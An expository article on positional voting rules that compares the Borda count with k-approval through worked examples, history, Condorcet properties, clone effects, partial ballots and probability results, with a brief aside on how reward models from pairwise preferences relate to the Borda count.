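# Borda count and k-approval: how two ways of scoring rankings differ, and how the choice changes verdicts on fairness and welfare

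## The two rules and one election in which they disagree

The Borda count and k-approval are two ways of turning rankings into points. Each voter ranks the options, which might be candidates, budget plans or schools, from best to worst. Under the Borda count, an option loses the same amount for each step down a voter's list. Under k-approval, an option gets one point from each voter who ranks it in the top k places and none from the others, so with k = 3 a third place is worth as much as a first and a fourth place is worth nothing. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the Formula One championship and the Eurovision Song Contest as other examples of scoring by place.

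The two rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. After a few definitions, an example with three options and 17 voters shows this.

### From rankings to points

A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. Assume for now that every voter ranks all the options, without ties, and write m for the number of options. A score vector lists the points an option gets for each place in a ranking, from first to mth. The points can stay the same from one place to the next but can't increase, and first place must be worth more than last. A scoring rule adds up the points each option collects across the profile, and the option with the highest total wins. If options tie for the highest total, the rule returns all of them, and a separate method, such as a coin toss, has to break the tie.

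The Borda count is the scoring rule with the vector m−1, m−2, ..., 1, 0 for m options, or 3, 2, 1, 0 for four. Equivalently, as *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* (2021) describes it, each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

k-approval is the scoring rule with 1 for the first k places and 0 for the rest. An option's total is then a head count, the number of voters who have it among their top k, which is how *k-Approval Veto* (2025) defines the score. The number k belongs to the rule, and voters have no say in it. At k = 1 the rule is plurality, the familiar vote in which only first choices count. At k = m−1 it is veto, under which every option except a voter's last choice gets a point, so the winner is the option that the fewest voters put last. Veto has several other names, among them anti-plurality and negative voting, both of which appear in *Measuring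 Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018). Going one step further, to k = m, would be pointless: every option would get a point from everybody.

Different score vectors can define the same rule. Multiplying every number in a vector by a positive amount α and then adding a constant β to each changes neither the winner nor the order of the other options. If n voters gave an option a total of S before, its new total is αS + nβ. The term nβ is the same for every option, because each voter places each option exactly once, and multiplying by a positive number keeps larger totals larger. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) concludes that every scoring rule has infinitely many equivalent vectors. With three options, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 50, 0 both give the Borda count. With four, the vector 7, 7, 2, 2 is 2-approval, because subtracting 2 and dividing by 5 gives 1, 1, 0, 0. Any vector with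 only two different values reduces to k-approval for some k in this way, and *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) uses this to treat all such rules together.

With three options, any scoring rule can be rescaled so that first place gets 1 point and last place gets 0, which leaves only w, the points for second place, to choose. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, writes every three-option rule this way, so a rule that gives 6, 5 and 0 points becomes 1, 5/6, 0. Plurality has w = 0, the Borda count w = 1/2 and veto w = 1.

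Approval voting and k-approval are different rules. In approval voting, voters mark as many or as few options as they like, which *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) counts among the method's attractions. Under k-approval, each voter in effect approves exactly k options. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) gives k-approval as another name for Bloc voting, in which each voter names up to k candidates and the k highest scorers win seats. Here k-approval always means the single-winner rule.

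### Seventeen voters

Five voters rank the options A, B, C. Four rank them A, C, B. Eight rank them C, B, A.

| | 5 voters | 4 voters | 8 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | C |
| Second | B | C | B |
| Third | C | B | A |

Under plurality, A gets 5 + 4 = 9 points, C gets 8 and B gets none. A wins.

With three options, 2-approval is the same as veto. B wins with 13 points, 5 from the voters in the left-hand column and 8 from those in the right-hand column, although no voter ranks it first. C gets 4 + 8 = 12 points, and A still has 9 because no voter ranks it second.

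Borda count gives a candidate 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third place. A gets 9 × 2 = 18 points, and B gets 13 × 1 = 13. C gets 8 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 20 and wins.

| Rule | Points for each place | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (1-approval) | 1, 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | A |
| 2-approval (veto) | 1, 1, 0 | 9 | 13 | 12 | B |
| Borda count | 2, 1, 0 | 18 | 13 | 20 | C |

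With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, the totals are 35 for A, 30 for B and 37 for C. Each is 17 higher than with 2, 1 and 0 points, one point more per voter, so C still wins.

The Borda row is the sum of the two rows above it because, with m options, an option's Borda score is always the sum of its k-approval scores for every k from 1 to m−1. An option that a voter ranks in place j earns a point under k-approval for each k from j to m−1. That makes m−j points, which is its Borda score from that voter.

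Any of the three options could win under approval voting. If every voter approves only a first choice, A wins by 9 to 8. If everyone approves two options, B wins. If the four voters with the ranking A, C, B approve both A and C while everyone else approves one option, C beats A by 12 to 9. The rankings are the same each time, but the number of options each voter approves changes. A ranking does not record that number, so approval voting is not a scoring rule.

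A profile can also be used to compare options two at a time. One option beats another if more voters rank it higher than rank it lower. A Condorcet winner beats every other option, and a Condorcet loser loses to every other option. Both are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A profile may have neither a Condorcet winner nor a Condorcet loser. For example, if three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

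In the 17-voter profile, A beats both B and C by 9 to 8, so it is the Condorcet winner. Its nine first places also give it an outright majority. B loses to A by 8 to 9 and to C by 5 to 12, so it is the Condorcet loser. Plurality elects A, the Borda count elects C, and 2-approval elects B.

### The worth of second place

The three results belong to a single picture. Give first place 1 point, last place 0 and second place w, with w anywhere from 0 to 1. The totals are

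- A: 9
- B: 13w
- C: 8 + 4w

A's total stays at 9 because A has no second places. C overtakes A when 8 + 4w is greater than 9, that is, when w passes 1/4. B overtakes A at w = 9/13 (about 0.69), which affects only the order behind C. B overtakes C when 13w is greater than 8 + 4w, that is, when w passes 8/9.

| Worth of second place | Order of the options |
|---|---|
| below 1/4 | A, C, B |
| from 1/4 to 9/13 | C, A, B |
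| from 9/13 to 8/9 | C, B, A |
| above 8/9 | B, C, A |

At the boundaries, two options tie. The order at the bottom of the table is the reverse of the order at the top. No election with three options can produce more orders than this as w changes, because each total is a straight line in w and three lines cross at most three times, which allows at most four different orders. Saari calls the path of tallies that a profile traces as w changes its procedure line.

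C wins under a wide range of rules. It wins under the Borda count, under a rule that gives 10, 3 and 0 points, and under one that gives 6, 5 and 0, where the totals are 68 for C, 65 for B and 54 for A. A wins only if second place is worth less than a quarter of first place, and B wins only if second place is worth almost as much as first. With three options, the two forms of k-approval are plurality, which gives second place nothing, and 2-approval, which gives it as much as first place. The Borda count gives it half as much. Each option's total changes linearly with the value of second place, so an option that wins under both plurality and 2-approval also wins under the Borda count.

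Elections with more candidates leave more room for disagreement. Saari reports that a single profile of ten candidates can yield more than 84 million different rankings as the score vector changes. Lecture slides from Colgate University give a theorem of Saari's that generalises the 17-voter case. For any number of options from three up, there is a profile in which each form of k-approval elects a different option and the Borda count elects the remaining one. In the slides' example, with five options and 15 voters, plurality elects A, 2-approval B, 3-approval C and veto D, while the Borda count elects E by 33 points to A's 32.

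Such profiles were found by deliberate search, so they don't show how often scoring rules disagree in elections that nobody designed. Estimates usually start by assuming impartial culture, meaning that each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three candidates, each of the six possible rankings has probability 1/6. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2000), in *The probability that all weighted scoring rules elect the same winner*, simulated large electorates under this assumption and found that all scoring rules agree on the winner with probability 0.535 when there are three candidates. Some pair of scoring rules therefore disagrees in nearly half of these elections, and by the straight-line argument, plurality and veto disagree whenever that happens. The probability that all scoring rules agree drops significantly with more candidates.

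The figure probably overstates how often the rules disagree among real voters. In *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions*, Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski grant that impartial culture, which treats every ranking as equally likely, is arguably the most neutral assumption, but note that actual preferences are usually far from uniform. They study single-peaked preferences instead, which arise when the options lie along a line, such as left to right in politics, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite point. Under the two standard random models of such preferences, large families of scoring rules agree far more often. The 17-voter profile could not come from either model, because each of its three options is somebody's last choice, whereas with three options on a line the middle one is never anybody's last choice.

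### Where the rules come from

Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman then serving as a lawyer at the Council of Basel, described the Borda count long before it had that name. His treatise on church and empire, written in 1433 and 1434, proposed it for electing the king of the Romans, the future emperor. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim reconstruct the method in a chapter of *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (ed. Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto, 2008). Each of the seven prince electors receives one ballot per candidate. With ten candidates, the elector marks a 1 for the least suitable, a 2 for the next and so on up to 10 for the best, then throws the ballots into a sack. A priest reads them out, a teller adds up the numbers, and the candidate with the highest total becomes king.

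To guard against vanity, Cusa did not give an elector who was also a candidate the ballot with his own name on it. Hägele and Pukelsheim show that this rule can make a unanimous favourite lose. Suppose that all seven electors think the same man best, that he is one of them, and that they also agree on who is second. The favourite gets six marks of 10, a total of 60, and the runner-up wins with seven marks of 9, a total of 63. The example also shows why adding a constant to every mark is harmless only when every voter ranks every option. Subtracting 10 from every mark gives the favourite 0 and the runner-up −7, so the favourite wins.

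Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and navigator, arrived at the method separately; Hägele and Pukelsheim find no indication that he took it from Cusa. He called it election by order of merit. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda assigns last place a merit of a, second-to-last a + b, the place above that a + 2b, and so on. He justified the equal steps by arguing that when a voter ranks A, then B, then C, the ballot gives no reason to put B nearer to A than to C. He also argued that because all voters count equally, a given place must be worth the same on every ballot. He saw that the values of a and b don't affect the result, and set both to 1. He criticized plurality, which he called the ordinary method, using an example of 21 voters in which the plurality winner loses head-to-head to both rivals.

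Borda's paper appears in the Paris Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, with a note that he had presented the ideas in June 1770. But Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, found in the Academy's minutes that Borda read the paper on 21 July 1784, a week after Condorcet had announced a book on the mathematics of voting. Condorcet, who edited the Academy's volumes as its secretary, put the paper into the 1781 volume, which was then at the press. No historian has found an archival trace of the 1770 version.

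### Choosing an outcome and measuring one

Borda thought of his points as quantities of merit, and the candidate with the most won the election. This combines two steps that *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) describes in sequence in its general account of voting rules. A score measures the quality of each option for the given profile, and the rule then chooses the option with the highest score. The scores can be calculated without using them to choose a winner.

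Suppose the 17 voters are a committee that has already picked A by plurality, and an outsider wants to know how good a choice it was. The outsider has only the rankings, so the points have to stand in for how much each voter likes the result (an imputed utility). On the Borda scale of 2, 1, 0, A averages 18/17, or about 1.06 points per voter, compared with 1.18 for C and 0.76 for B. On the 2-approval scale, A is one of the top two options for 53% of the voters, compared with 71% for C and 76% for B. By first choices alone, A does best, with 53% against 47% for C and none for B. B would therefore have been a worse choice than A by Borda points or first choices, but a better one by 2-approval.

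Some of these comparisons are uninformative because they score a rule on the quantity it maximizes. The Borda count picks the option with the most Borda points, so when voters rank the options honestly, no other rule can beat it on Borda points. The same is true of k-approval and k-approval points, for each value of k.

Scoring rules also matter outside elections. When a city assigns school places, there is no single winner, and a pupil may get a first choice or a fifth. Researchers can compare two assignment methods by giving each pupil points for the rank of the school received and adding them up. The points matter more here than in a vote, because they reflect assumptions about how much worse off a pupil is with a lower choice. Borda points imply that falling from first choice to second is as bad for a pupil as falling from fourth to fifth, while k-approval points imply that a pupil's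 top k schools are all equally good and the rest equally bad.

Adding a constant to every position's score doesn't change the winner, but it does change the winner's lead as a percentage. On the 2, 1, 0 scale, C scores 20 and A scores 18, a lead of 11%. On the 3, 2, 1 scale, the totals are 37 and 35, a lead of under 6%.

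## How much a lower preference counts

When a voter moves an option up one place, the option gains one point under the Borda count, wherever in the ranking the move happens. Under k-approval it gains a point only if it moves from place k+1 to place k. With ten options and k = 3, an option that climbs from tenth place to fourth gains six points under the Borda count and none under 3-approval. If it then climbs to third, it gains one point under either rule.

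3-approval therefore uses much less of each ranking than Borda count does. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and 3-approval reduces these to 120 distinct ballots, one for each possible set of three favourites.

### Scores as sums over cutoffs

In the 17-voter profile, each option's Borda score was the sum of its plurality and 2-approval scores. Every scoring rule breaks down in a similar way. Write s₁, s₂, ..., sₘ for the points and set the last, sₘ, to 0, which changes no result. An option in place j gets sⱼ points from that ballot, and sⱼ is the sum of all the drops between neighbouring places from j down to the bottom. The drop from place k to place k+1 is part of that sum exactly when the option is in the top k, which is also when k-approval would give it a point. Let Tₖ(x) be the number of voters who put x in their top k. Adding up over all voters gives

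score of x = (s₁ − s₂) × T₁(x) + (s₂ − s₃) × T₂(x) + ... + (sₘ₋₁ − sₘ) × Tₘ₋₁(x)

Any score vector is a weighted sum of k-approval vectors, where the weight on each k is the drop in points from place k to place k + 1. Viappiani (2019), in *Robust Winner Determination in Positional Scoring Rules with Uncertain Weights*, uses this form to choose a winner when it is unclear what the points should be.

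The weights show what a points system emphasizes. The Borda count puts a weight of 1 on every cutoff, while k-approval puts all its weight on a single cutoff. The Eurovision Song Contest awards 12, 10, 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1 point for tenth place, so its weights are 2 on each of the first two cutoffs, 1 on each of the next eight and 0 after that. Nauru elects its parliament with 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. This gives weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, with more than half the total on the cutoff between first and second place.

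None of the weights can be negative, because points never rise going down a ranking. So if more voters rank x than y in their top k at every cutoff k, x scores higher than y under every scoring rule, and an option that leads all its rivals this way always wins. The converse also holds, because if y leads at even one cutoff, say the top four, then 4-approval puts y above x. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) calls this relation position dominance and notes that it has no cycles, although it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Two methods of assigning pupils to schools can be compared in the same way, using the share of pupils who get one of their top k schools.

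No option in the 17-voter profile dominates another, because the order by first places is A, C, B and the order by places in the top two is the reverse. Considering only a narrower family of rules can settle more comparisons. In many sports, the drop in points from one place to the next shrinks or stays level going down the ranking. Viappiani calls such points convex. Any convex vector is a weighted sum of the vectors 1, 0, 0, ...; 2, 1, 0, ...; 3, 2, 1, 0, ... and so on, so we only need to compare running totals of the cutoff counts. These are 8 and 8 + 12 = 20 for C, and 0 and 13 for B, so C beats B under every convex rule. The Borda count, with its equal drops, is the limiting case of this family. For k of 2 or more, k-approval falls outside it, and 2-approval puts B ahead of C.

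### Borda scores as head-to-head votes

An option earns one Borda point on a ballot for each rival ranked below it, and each point is also a vote for that option over that rival in a head-to-head contest. An option's Borda score is therefore the total number of votes it wins in all its head-to-head contests. In the 17-voter profile, A's 18 points are 9 votes against each rival, and C's 20 are 8 votes against A and 12 against B. C loses to A by one vote but wins the Borda count because it gets three more votes against B than A does.

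Dividing a candidate's Borda score by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers that candidate to a randomly chosen rival. This probability is 20/34, or 59%, for C, 53% for A and 38% for B.

The head-to-head results are enough to work out a Borda count, but not a k-approval score. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, every head-to-head contest is a tie and each candidate gets 2 Borda points, but 2-approval elects B. If the two voters instead rank B, A, C and C, A, B, the head-to-head results and Borda scores are the same, but 2-approval elects A.

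Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same link. If x does better than y against every option, counting the margin of each win or loss, it would be odd to elect y. The Borda count is the only scoring rule that never does so. It also never elects a Condorcet loser, an option that gets less than half the votes in every head-to-head contest. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, credit Fishburn and Gehrlein with showing that no other scoring rule has this property.

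### Adding and removing options

On a single ballot, the Borda gap between two options is one point plus one for every option between them. A third option can therefore change the result between the other two. In the 17-voter profile, B came last in the Borda count and was the Condorcet loser, but removing it changes the winner from C to A. With B present, C beats A by 20 points to 18; without B, A beats C by 9 votes to 8. B sat between A and C on 13 ballots, adding a point to C's lead over A on eight of them and to A's lead over C on the other five. Removing B therefore shifts the margin by three points in A's favor.

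All scoring rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous. It requires the order of two options in the result to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule based on rankings can meet this condition and always respect unanimous preferences unless a single voter dictates the outcome. Eric Maskin proposed a weaker version that also lets the order depend on how many options each voter ranks between the two. Among scoring rules, only the Borda count meets it.

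k-approval fails it in a different way. Add an option D to the 17-voter profile and let everyone rank it first. Under 2-approval, D gets 17 points and takes up one of the two places on every ballot, so the others compete for the one that remains. A gets 9 points, C gets 8 and B gets none. Without D, the order was B, C, A, the exact reverse. The Borda scores of A, B and C don't change at all. *Independence of unanimous winners* is the name that *How should we score athletes and candidates* (2019) gives to the requirement that removing such an option leave the order of the rest alone, and there is a matching requirement for an option that everyone ranks last. The Borda count is the only scoring rule that meets either requirement together with reversal symmetry, under which a sole winner must stop winning if all the voters turn their rankings upside down.

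In practice, new options are often near-copies of existing ones, such as a second candidate from the same party or the same building plan in another colour, and rarely ones that everybody loves. Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In one version of the 17-voter profile with a clone A′ added, every voter ranks A′ directly below A. In another, the five voters who ranked A, B, C put A′ directly above A instead.

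| Rule | Winner without A′ | A′ below A on every ballot | A′ above A on five ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A (9 points, C 8) | C (8 points, A′ 5, A 4) |
| 2-approval | B | A and A′ tie (9 each, B and C 8 each) | A and A′ tie (9 each, B and C 8 each) |
| Borda count | C | A (35 points, C 28) | A (30 points, C 28) |

Under plurality, a clone can only hurt a candidate, by splitting its first places. Under 2-approval, A′ takes second place on the nine ballots that A heads, so B and C get no points from them. Under the Borda count, A′ adds a point to A's lead over B and C on those nine ballots, while A's deficit stays the same on the eight ballots that rank it last of the original three.

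Nehring regards this as a serious fault in the Borda count. Suppose voters are choosing between two projects, A and B, and several slightly worse variants of A are added, such as the same project with a few pennies thrown away. Everyone prefers A to its variants, so the real choice is still between A and B. But voters who prefer A rank all the variants between A and B, while voters who prefer B rank B directly above A. If a share p of voters prefers A and there are c variants, A overtakes B once p(c + 1) is greater than 1 − p. With 5% of voters preferring A, 19 variants are enough, and enough variants can overturn any majority short of unanimity. 2-approval does even worse in this example, since a single variant is enough. With 100 voters, A gets a point from everyone and B gets only 95, although plurality still elects B by 95 to 5.

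The Borda count would have some justification if the options were mere labels and nobody knew that some were variants of others, because A's good record against them might then be a modest reason to think better of A. Nehring grants this but finds it implausible that enough variants should outweigh a majority of any size.

Nehring's remedy, the plurality-weighted Borda rule (Pluri-Borda), uses the same head-to-head totals as the Borda count but weights each rival by its share of first places instead of equally. A variant that nobody ranks first therefore gets no weight. An option's score is the chance that a randomly chosen voter prefers it to the favourite of another randomly chosen voter, counting a half when the option is itself that favourite. In the 17-voter profile, A scores 51%, C 48% and B 39%. A also wins when either version of A′ is included.

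Nehring also sets out drawbacks of Pluri-Borda. Suppose 51 voters rank P, Q, R, 29 rank Q, R, P, and 20 rank R, Q, P. Pluri-Borda elects Q, mainly because Q does so much better than P against R. If the last 20 voters move Q up to first place, R has no first places and loses its weight, so the extra support for Q makes it lose to P by 49 votes to 51. Removing R from the original profile also makes P win, even though Q and R are clones. Nehring defends the rule by arguing that the weights should respond when voters' favourites change, but doesn't claim that first places are the ideal weights.

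Chatbot developers can end up using Borda count without choosing to. They ask people which of two responses they prefer, pool the answers and fit a reward score to each response, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one over the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people's preferences differ, these scores rank the responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a score that can take any value for each response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the ranking depends on which responses the developers sample, so near-duplicates can change it. They also point out that if developers replace the answers on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, the scores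 rank responses by how many pairwise contests they win.

Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measured how much removing a candidate changes the order of the others, using 1,070 Scottish local elections and simulated ones. They removed each candidate in turn, recounted, and counted how many swaps of neighbouring candidates it takes to turn the old order of the remaining candidates into the new one. A score of 1 means that no removal changes the order, and 0 means that every removal reverses it completely. In the 17-voter profile, only removing B changes the Borda order, so the Borda count scores 2/3, while plurality scores 1. A second measure uses the pair of candidates on which the result goes most against the voters. It divides the share of voters who agree with the result on that pair by the share who disagree, and equals 1 if the result overrules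 no majority.

On the Scottish data, the Borda count had the highest score on both measures more often than plurality, 2-approval, 3-approval or the single transferable vote, the Scottish system of eliminating candidates and transferring their votes. For example, in the 2022 election in one Renfrewshire ward with five candidates, the Borda count and 2-approval both scored 0.93 for stability and 1 for majorities. 3-approval scored 0.90 and 0.75, and plurality 0.80 and 0.44. The last figure means that plurality ordered some pair of candidates in a way that only about 31% of voters agreed with. So a rule can do well on these ballots despite the failures that clones and invented profiles bring out. Sana and colleagues don't present their measures as tests of fairness, since stability and majority rule can work against proportional representation.

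### Unfinished rankings

Voters in the Scottish elections often rank only as many candidates as there are seats, usually three or four, and Sana and colleagues give the rest no points. This is one of several ways to score unranked candidates. The Borda count can give an option one point for every option below it, or m − 1 points minus one for every option above it, or one point for every option below it and half a point for every tie. These rules give the same scores for a complete ranking of m options, but different scores for an unfinished ballot, because the unranked options are below all the ranked ones and tied with each other. If a voter ranks r of the m options, each unranked option gets 0 points under the first rule, m − r − 1 under the second and half of that under the third. Ranked options get their usual points under all three.

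Terzopoulou and Endriss compare these versions under the names pessimistic, optimistic and averaged Borda. Their example has three voters and four options. One voter ranks only W and then X, another ranks only X, and the third ranks all four in the order Y, Z, W, X.

| Option | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Z | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
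| Winner | X | W and Y | W and X |

A voter who ranks only X puts it three points ahead of every rival under pessimistic Borda, two under averaged Borda and one under optimistic Borda.

The three versions belong to one family, in which the ranked options get m − 1, m − 2 and so on, and the unranked options all get the same lower score. For each version, Terzopoulou and Endriss identify a property that no other rule in the family has. Under pessimistic Borda, an unranked option's score does not depend on how many other options are unranked. Under optimistic Borda, the last option on a voter's list keeps the same score if the voter leaves it off. Averaged Borda is the only version that always declares a tie among all the options when every head-to-head contest is a tie.

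Averaging matters most for the link between Borda scores and head-to-head votes. If a voter who ranks neither of two options counts as half a vote for each, an option's averaged Borda score still equals its total votes across all head-to-head contests. Pessimistic Borda breaks this link and can elect a Condorcet loser. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example with nine voters and four options. Four voters rank only W, and the other five rank every option and put W last. W loses every contest by 5 to 4 but wins under pessimistic Borda, with 12 points to 10 for each of the others. Under averaged Borda, each of the others gets one more point from each of the four short ballots, for a total of 14.

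k-approval asks less of voters. Once a ballot has k ranked options, it settles every point, and what comes after doesn't matter. Difficulties arise only when a voter ranks fewer than k. Giving points to the ranked options alone lets each voter decide how many options to support, up to a limit of k, which brings the rule close to approval voting. The counterpart of averaging is to share the unused points equally. With k = 3 and five options, a voter who ranks just one would give it a point and each of the other four half a point.

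### Fixed k and growing k

The effect of k-approval depends on the number of options. With four options, 3-approval is the same as veto, and an option gets a point from every voter who doesn't rank it last. With 30 options, it gets a point only from voters who rank it in the top tenth. Adding an option that everyone ranks last doesn't change the other options' scores if k stays fixed. Under veto, however, k rises with the number of options. Adding such an option to the 17-voter profile gives A, B and C 17 points each, so B goes from winning to a three-way tie.

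Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017), in *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates*, describe how scoring rules behave as the number of options grows very large. They rescale places to run from 0 for first to 1 for last, and points to run from 1 for first place to 0 for last. The Borda count is then a straight line from 1 down to 0. If k is a fixed share of the options, say the top 30%, k-approval drops from 1 to 0 at the 30% mark. If k is a fixed number, such as 3 or 10, the drop moves ever closer to first place, and in the limit the rule looks the same as plurality.

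The weight given to lower preferences affects how good the winners are. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, voters have positions in a space of opinions, the candidates are a random sample of the voters, and voters rank candidates by how close they are. The distortion of an election is the winner's total distance to all voters divided by the lowest such total among the candidates. Under the Borda count, and under k-approval with k a fixed share of the candidates, the expected distortion stays below a fixed limit however many candidates run. Under plurality, veto and k-approval with a fixed k, it can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. With plurality or a small fixed k, many similar candidates near the centre of opinion divide the points of the voters there, so a remote candidate with a small group of loyal voters can win.

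The advantage depends on the candidates being typical of the voters. If an adversary chooses where the candidates stand, distortion can grow at least in proportion to the number of candidates under all of these rules, including the Borda count.

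## Majorities and head-to-head contests

Borda's complaint against plurality was that it can elect an option that most voters rank below every rival. His example has 21 voters.

| | 8 voters | 7 voters | 6 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | B |
| Third | C | A | A |

Plurality elects A, with 8 votes to 7 for B and 6 for C. But 13 of the 21 voters put A last, so A loses to each of the others by 13 to 8 and is the Condorcet loser. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third. The Borda count gives B 28 points, C 19 and A 16. B also beats C by 15 to 6, so the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner here. 2-approval also elects B, who gets a point from every voter.

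### The option that loses every contest

The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser. With n voters and m options, each voter gives out 0 + 1 + ... + (m−1) = m(m−1)/2 points, so the average score is n(m−1)/2. An option's Borda score equals the total number of votes it wins across its m−1 head-to-head contests. A Condorcet loser wins fewer than n/2 votes in each contest, so its score is below the average. Some other option must then score above the average, so the Condorcet loser can't win. In Borda's example, the average score is 21, and A, the Condorcet loser, scores 16.

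The same reasoning puts a Condorcet winner's Borda score above the average, so it can never finish last, though it can still finish second. In the 17-voter profile, the Condorcet winner A scores 18, above the average of 17 but below C's 20. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) gives an example with four options in which the Condorcet winner loses the Borda count by 14 points to 15.

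Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976) proved in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle* that no other scoring rule shares this protection. The case of three options shows why. Let w again be the worth of second place, and suppose first that w is more than 1/2. Let L voters rank Y, X, Z, another L rank Z, X, Y, and M rank Y, Z, X. The first two groups cancel out in X's contests with Y and Z, so the third makes X lose both. But X scores 2Lw points, against L + M for Y and L + Mw for Z, so X wins if L(2w − 1) > M. Under 2-approval, five voters are enough. With L = 2 and M = 1, X wins with 4 points to 3 for each rival, although it loses to each by 3 votes to 2.

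If w is less than 1/2, X needs a mix of first and last places instead. Suppose L voters hold each of the rankings X, Y, Z; X, Z, Y; Y, Z, X; and Z, Y, X, and M more rank Y, Z, X. X again loses both contests, but wins the election if L(1 − 2w) is greater than M. When w is exactly 1/2, both conditions become 0 > M, which is impossible.

*Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) reproduces calculations of how often this happens with three options and 101 voters, which Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes published in 2000. The probabilities apply to elections that have a Condorcet loser.

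| Worth of second place | Probability of electing the Condorcet loser |
|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 0.047 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 (Borda count) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 |
| 1 (2-approval) | 0.045 |

Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, give somewhat lower figures for very large electorates, 0.028 for plurality and 0.030 for 2-approval. They count all elections, including those without a Condorcet loser, and assume impartial anonymous culture, under which every possible division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. Lopsided electorates are therefore as likely as balanced ones, whereas under ordinary impartial culture a large electorate almost always splits nearly evenly among the rankings.

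As the table suggests, scoring rules closer to the Borda count elect a Condorcet loser less often on average, but a closer rule can still elect one in a profile where a more distant rule does not. Doi and Nakamura say that one rule dominates another if it elects a Condorcet loser only where the other does too, and in fewer cases. The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, so it dominates every other scoring rule. Doi and Nakamura proved that no other scoring rule dominates any rule.

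A rule that gives 10, 6 and 0 points is much closer to the Borda count than plurality is. In the first construction above, with L = 6 and M = 1, this rule elects the Condorcet loser X with 72 points, against 70 for Y and 66 for Z. Plurality gives X no points and elects Y.

Comparing the same rule with 2-approval takes more care, because both overvalue second place. In the five-voter profile, 2-approval elects the Condorcet loser and the 10, 6, 0 rule doesn't. A profile of 53 voters does the opposite:

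| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 2 |
| X, Z, Y | 12 |
| Y, X, Z | 12 |
| Y, Z, X | 15 |
| Z, X, Y | 12 |

X loses to both Y and Z by 26 votes to 27. The 10, 6, 0 rule elects it anyway, by 284 points to 282 for each of the others, while 2-approval elects Z by 39 to 38.

Doi and Nakamura extend the result to more options by adding them one at a time. They start with a three-option profile in which one rule elects the Condorcet loser X and the other doesn't, and put a new option V last on every ballot. X now beats V, so X is no longer a Condorcet loser. To make X lose to V, they first add three more groups of the same size. Each contains all six orders of X, Y and Z equally often, with V third on every ballot in the first group, second in the next and first in the last. In the combined electorate, V ties with X head-to-head and gets the average score, so it can't win. One extra voter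 who ranks V, Z, Y, X then makes X lose to V, and if the electorate is large enough, that ballot doesn't change the winner under either rule.

### The option that wins every contest

No scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) cites an example by the economist Hervé Moulin in which every scoring rule fails. Six voters rank A, B, C; three rank C, A, B; four rank B, A, C; and four rank B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 9 to 8 and C by 10 to 7. If first place is worth 1 point, second place w points (between 0 and 1) and third place 0, A scores 6 + 7w and B scores 8 + 6w. B therefore leads A by 2 − w, which is positive for every such w.

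A rule's Condorcet efficiency is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule picks that winner. This share depends heavily on how the voters' rankings arise. The following figures are for three options and very large electorates.

| Rule | Worth of second place | Impartial culture | Every division equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 76% | 88.1% |
| Most efficient rule in the last column | 0.372 | | 92.5% |
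| Borda count | 0.5 | 90% | 91.1% |
| 2-approval | 1 | 76% | 63.0% |

The impartial-culture figures follow from a formula by Gehrlein and Valognes in *Condorcet Efficiency*, and the others come from Wilson and Pritchard. Under impartial culture, efficiency rises steadily as w goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls symmetrically from 1/2 to 1. The Borda count (w = 1/2) therefore has the highest efficiency, and plurality (w = 0) and 2-approval (w = 1) tie.

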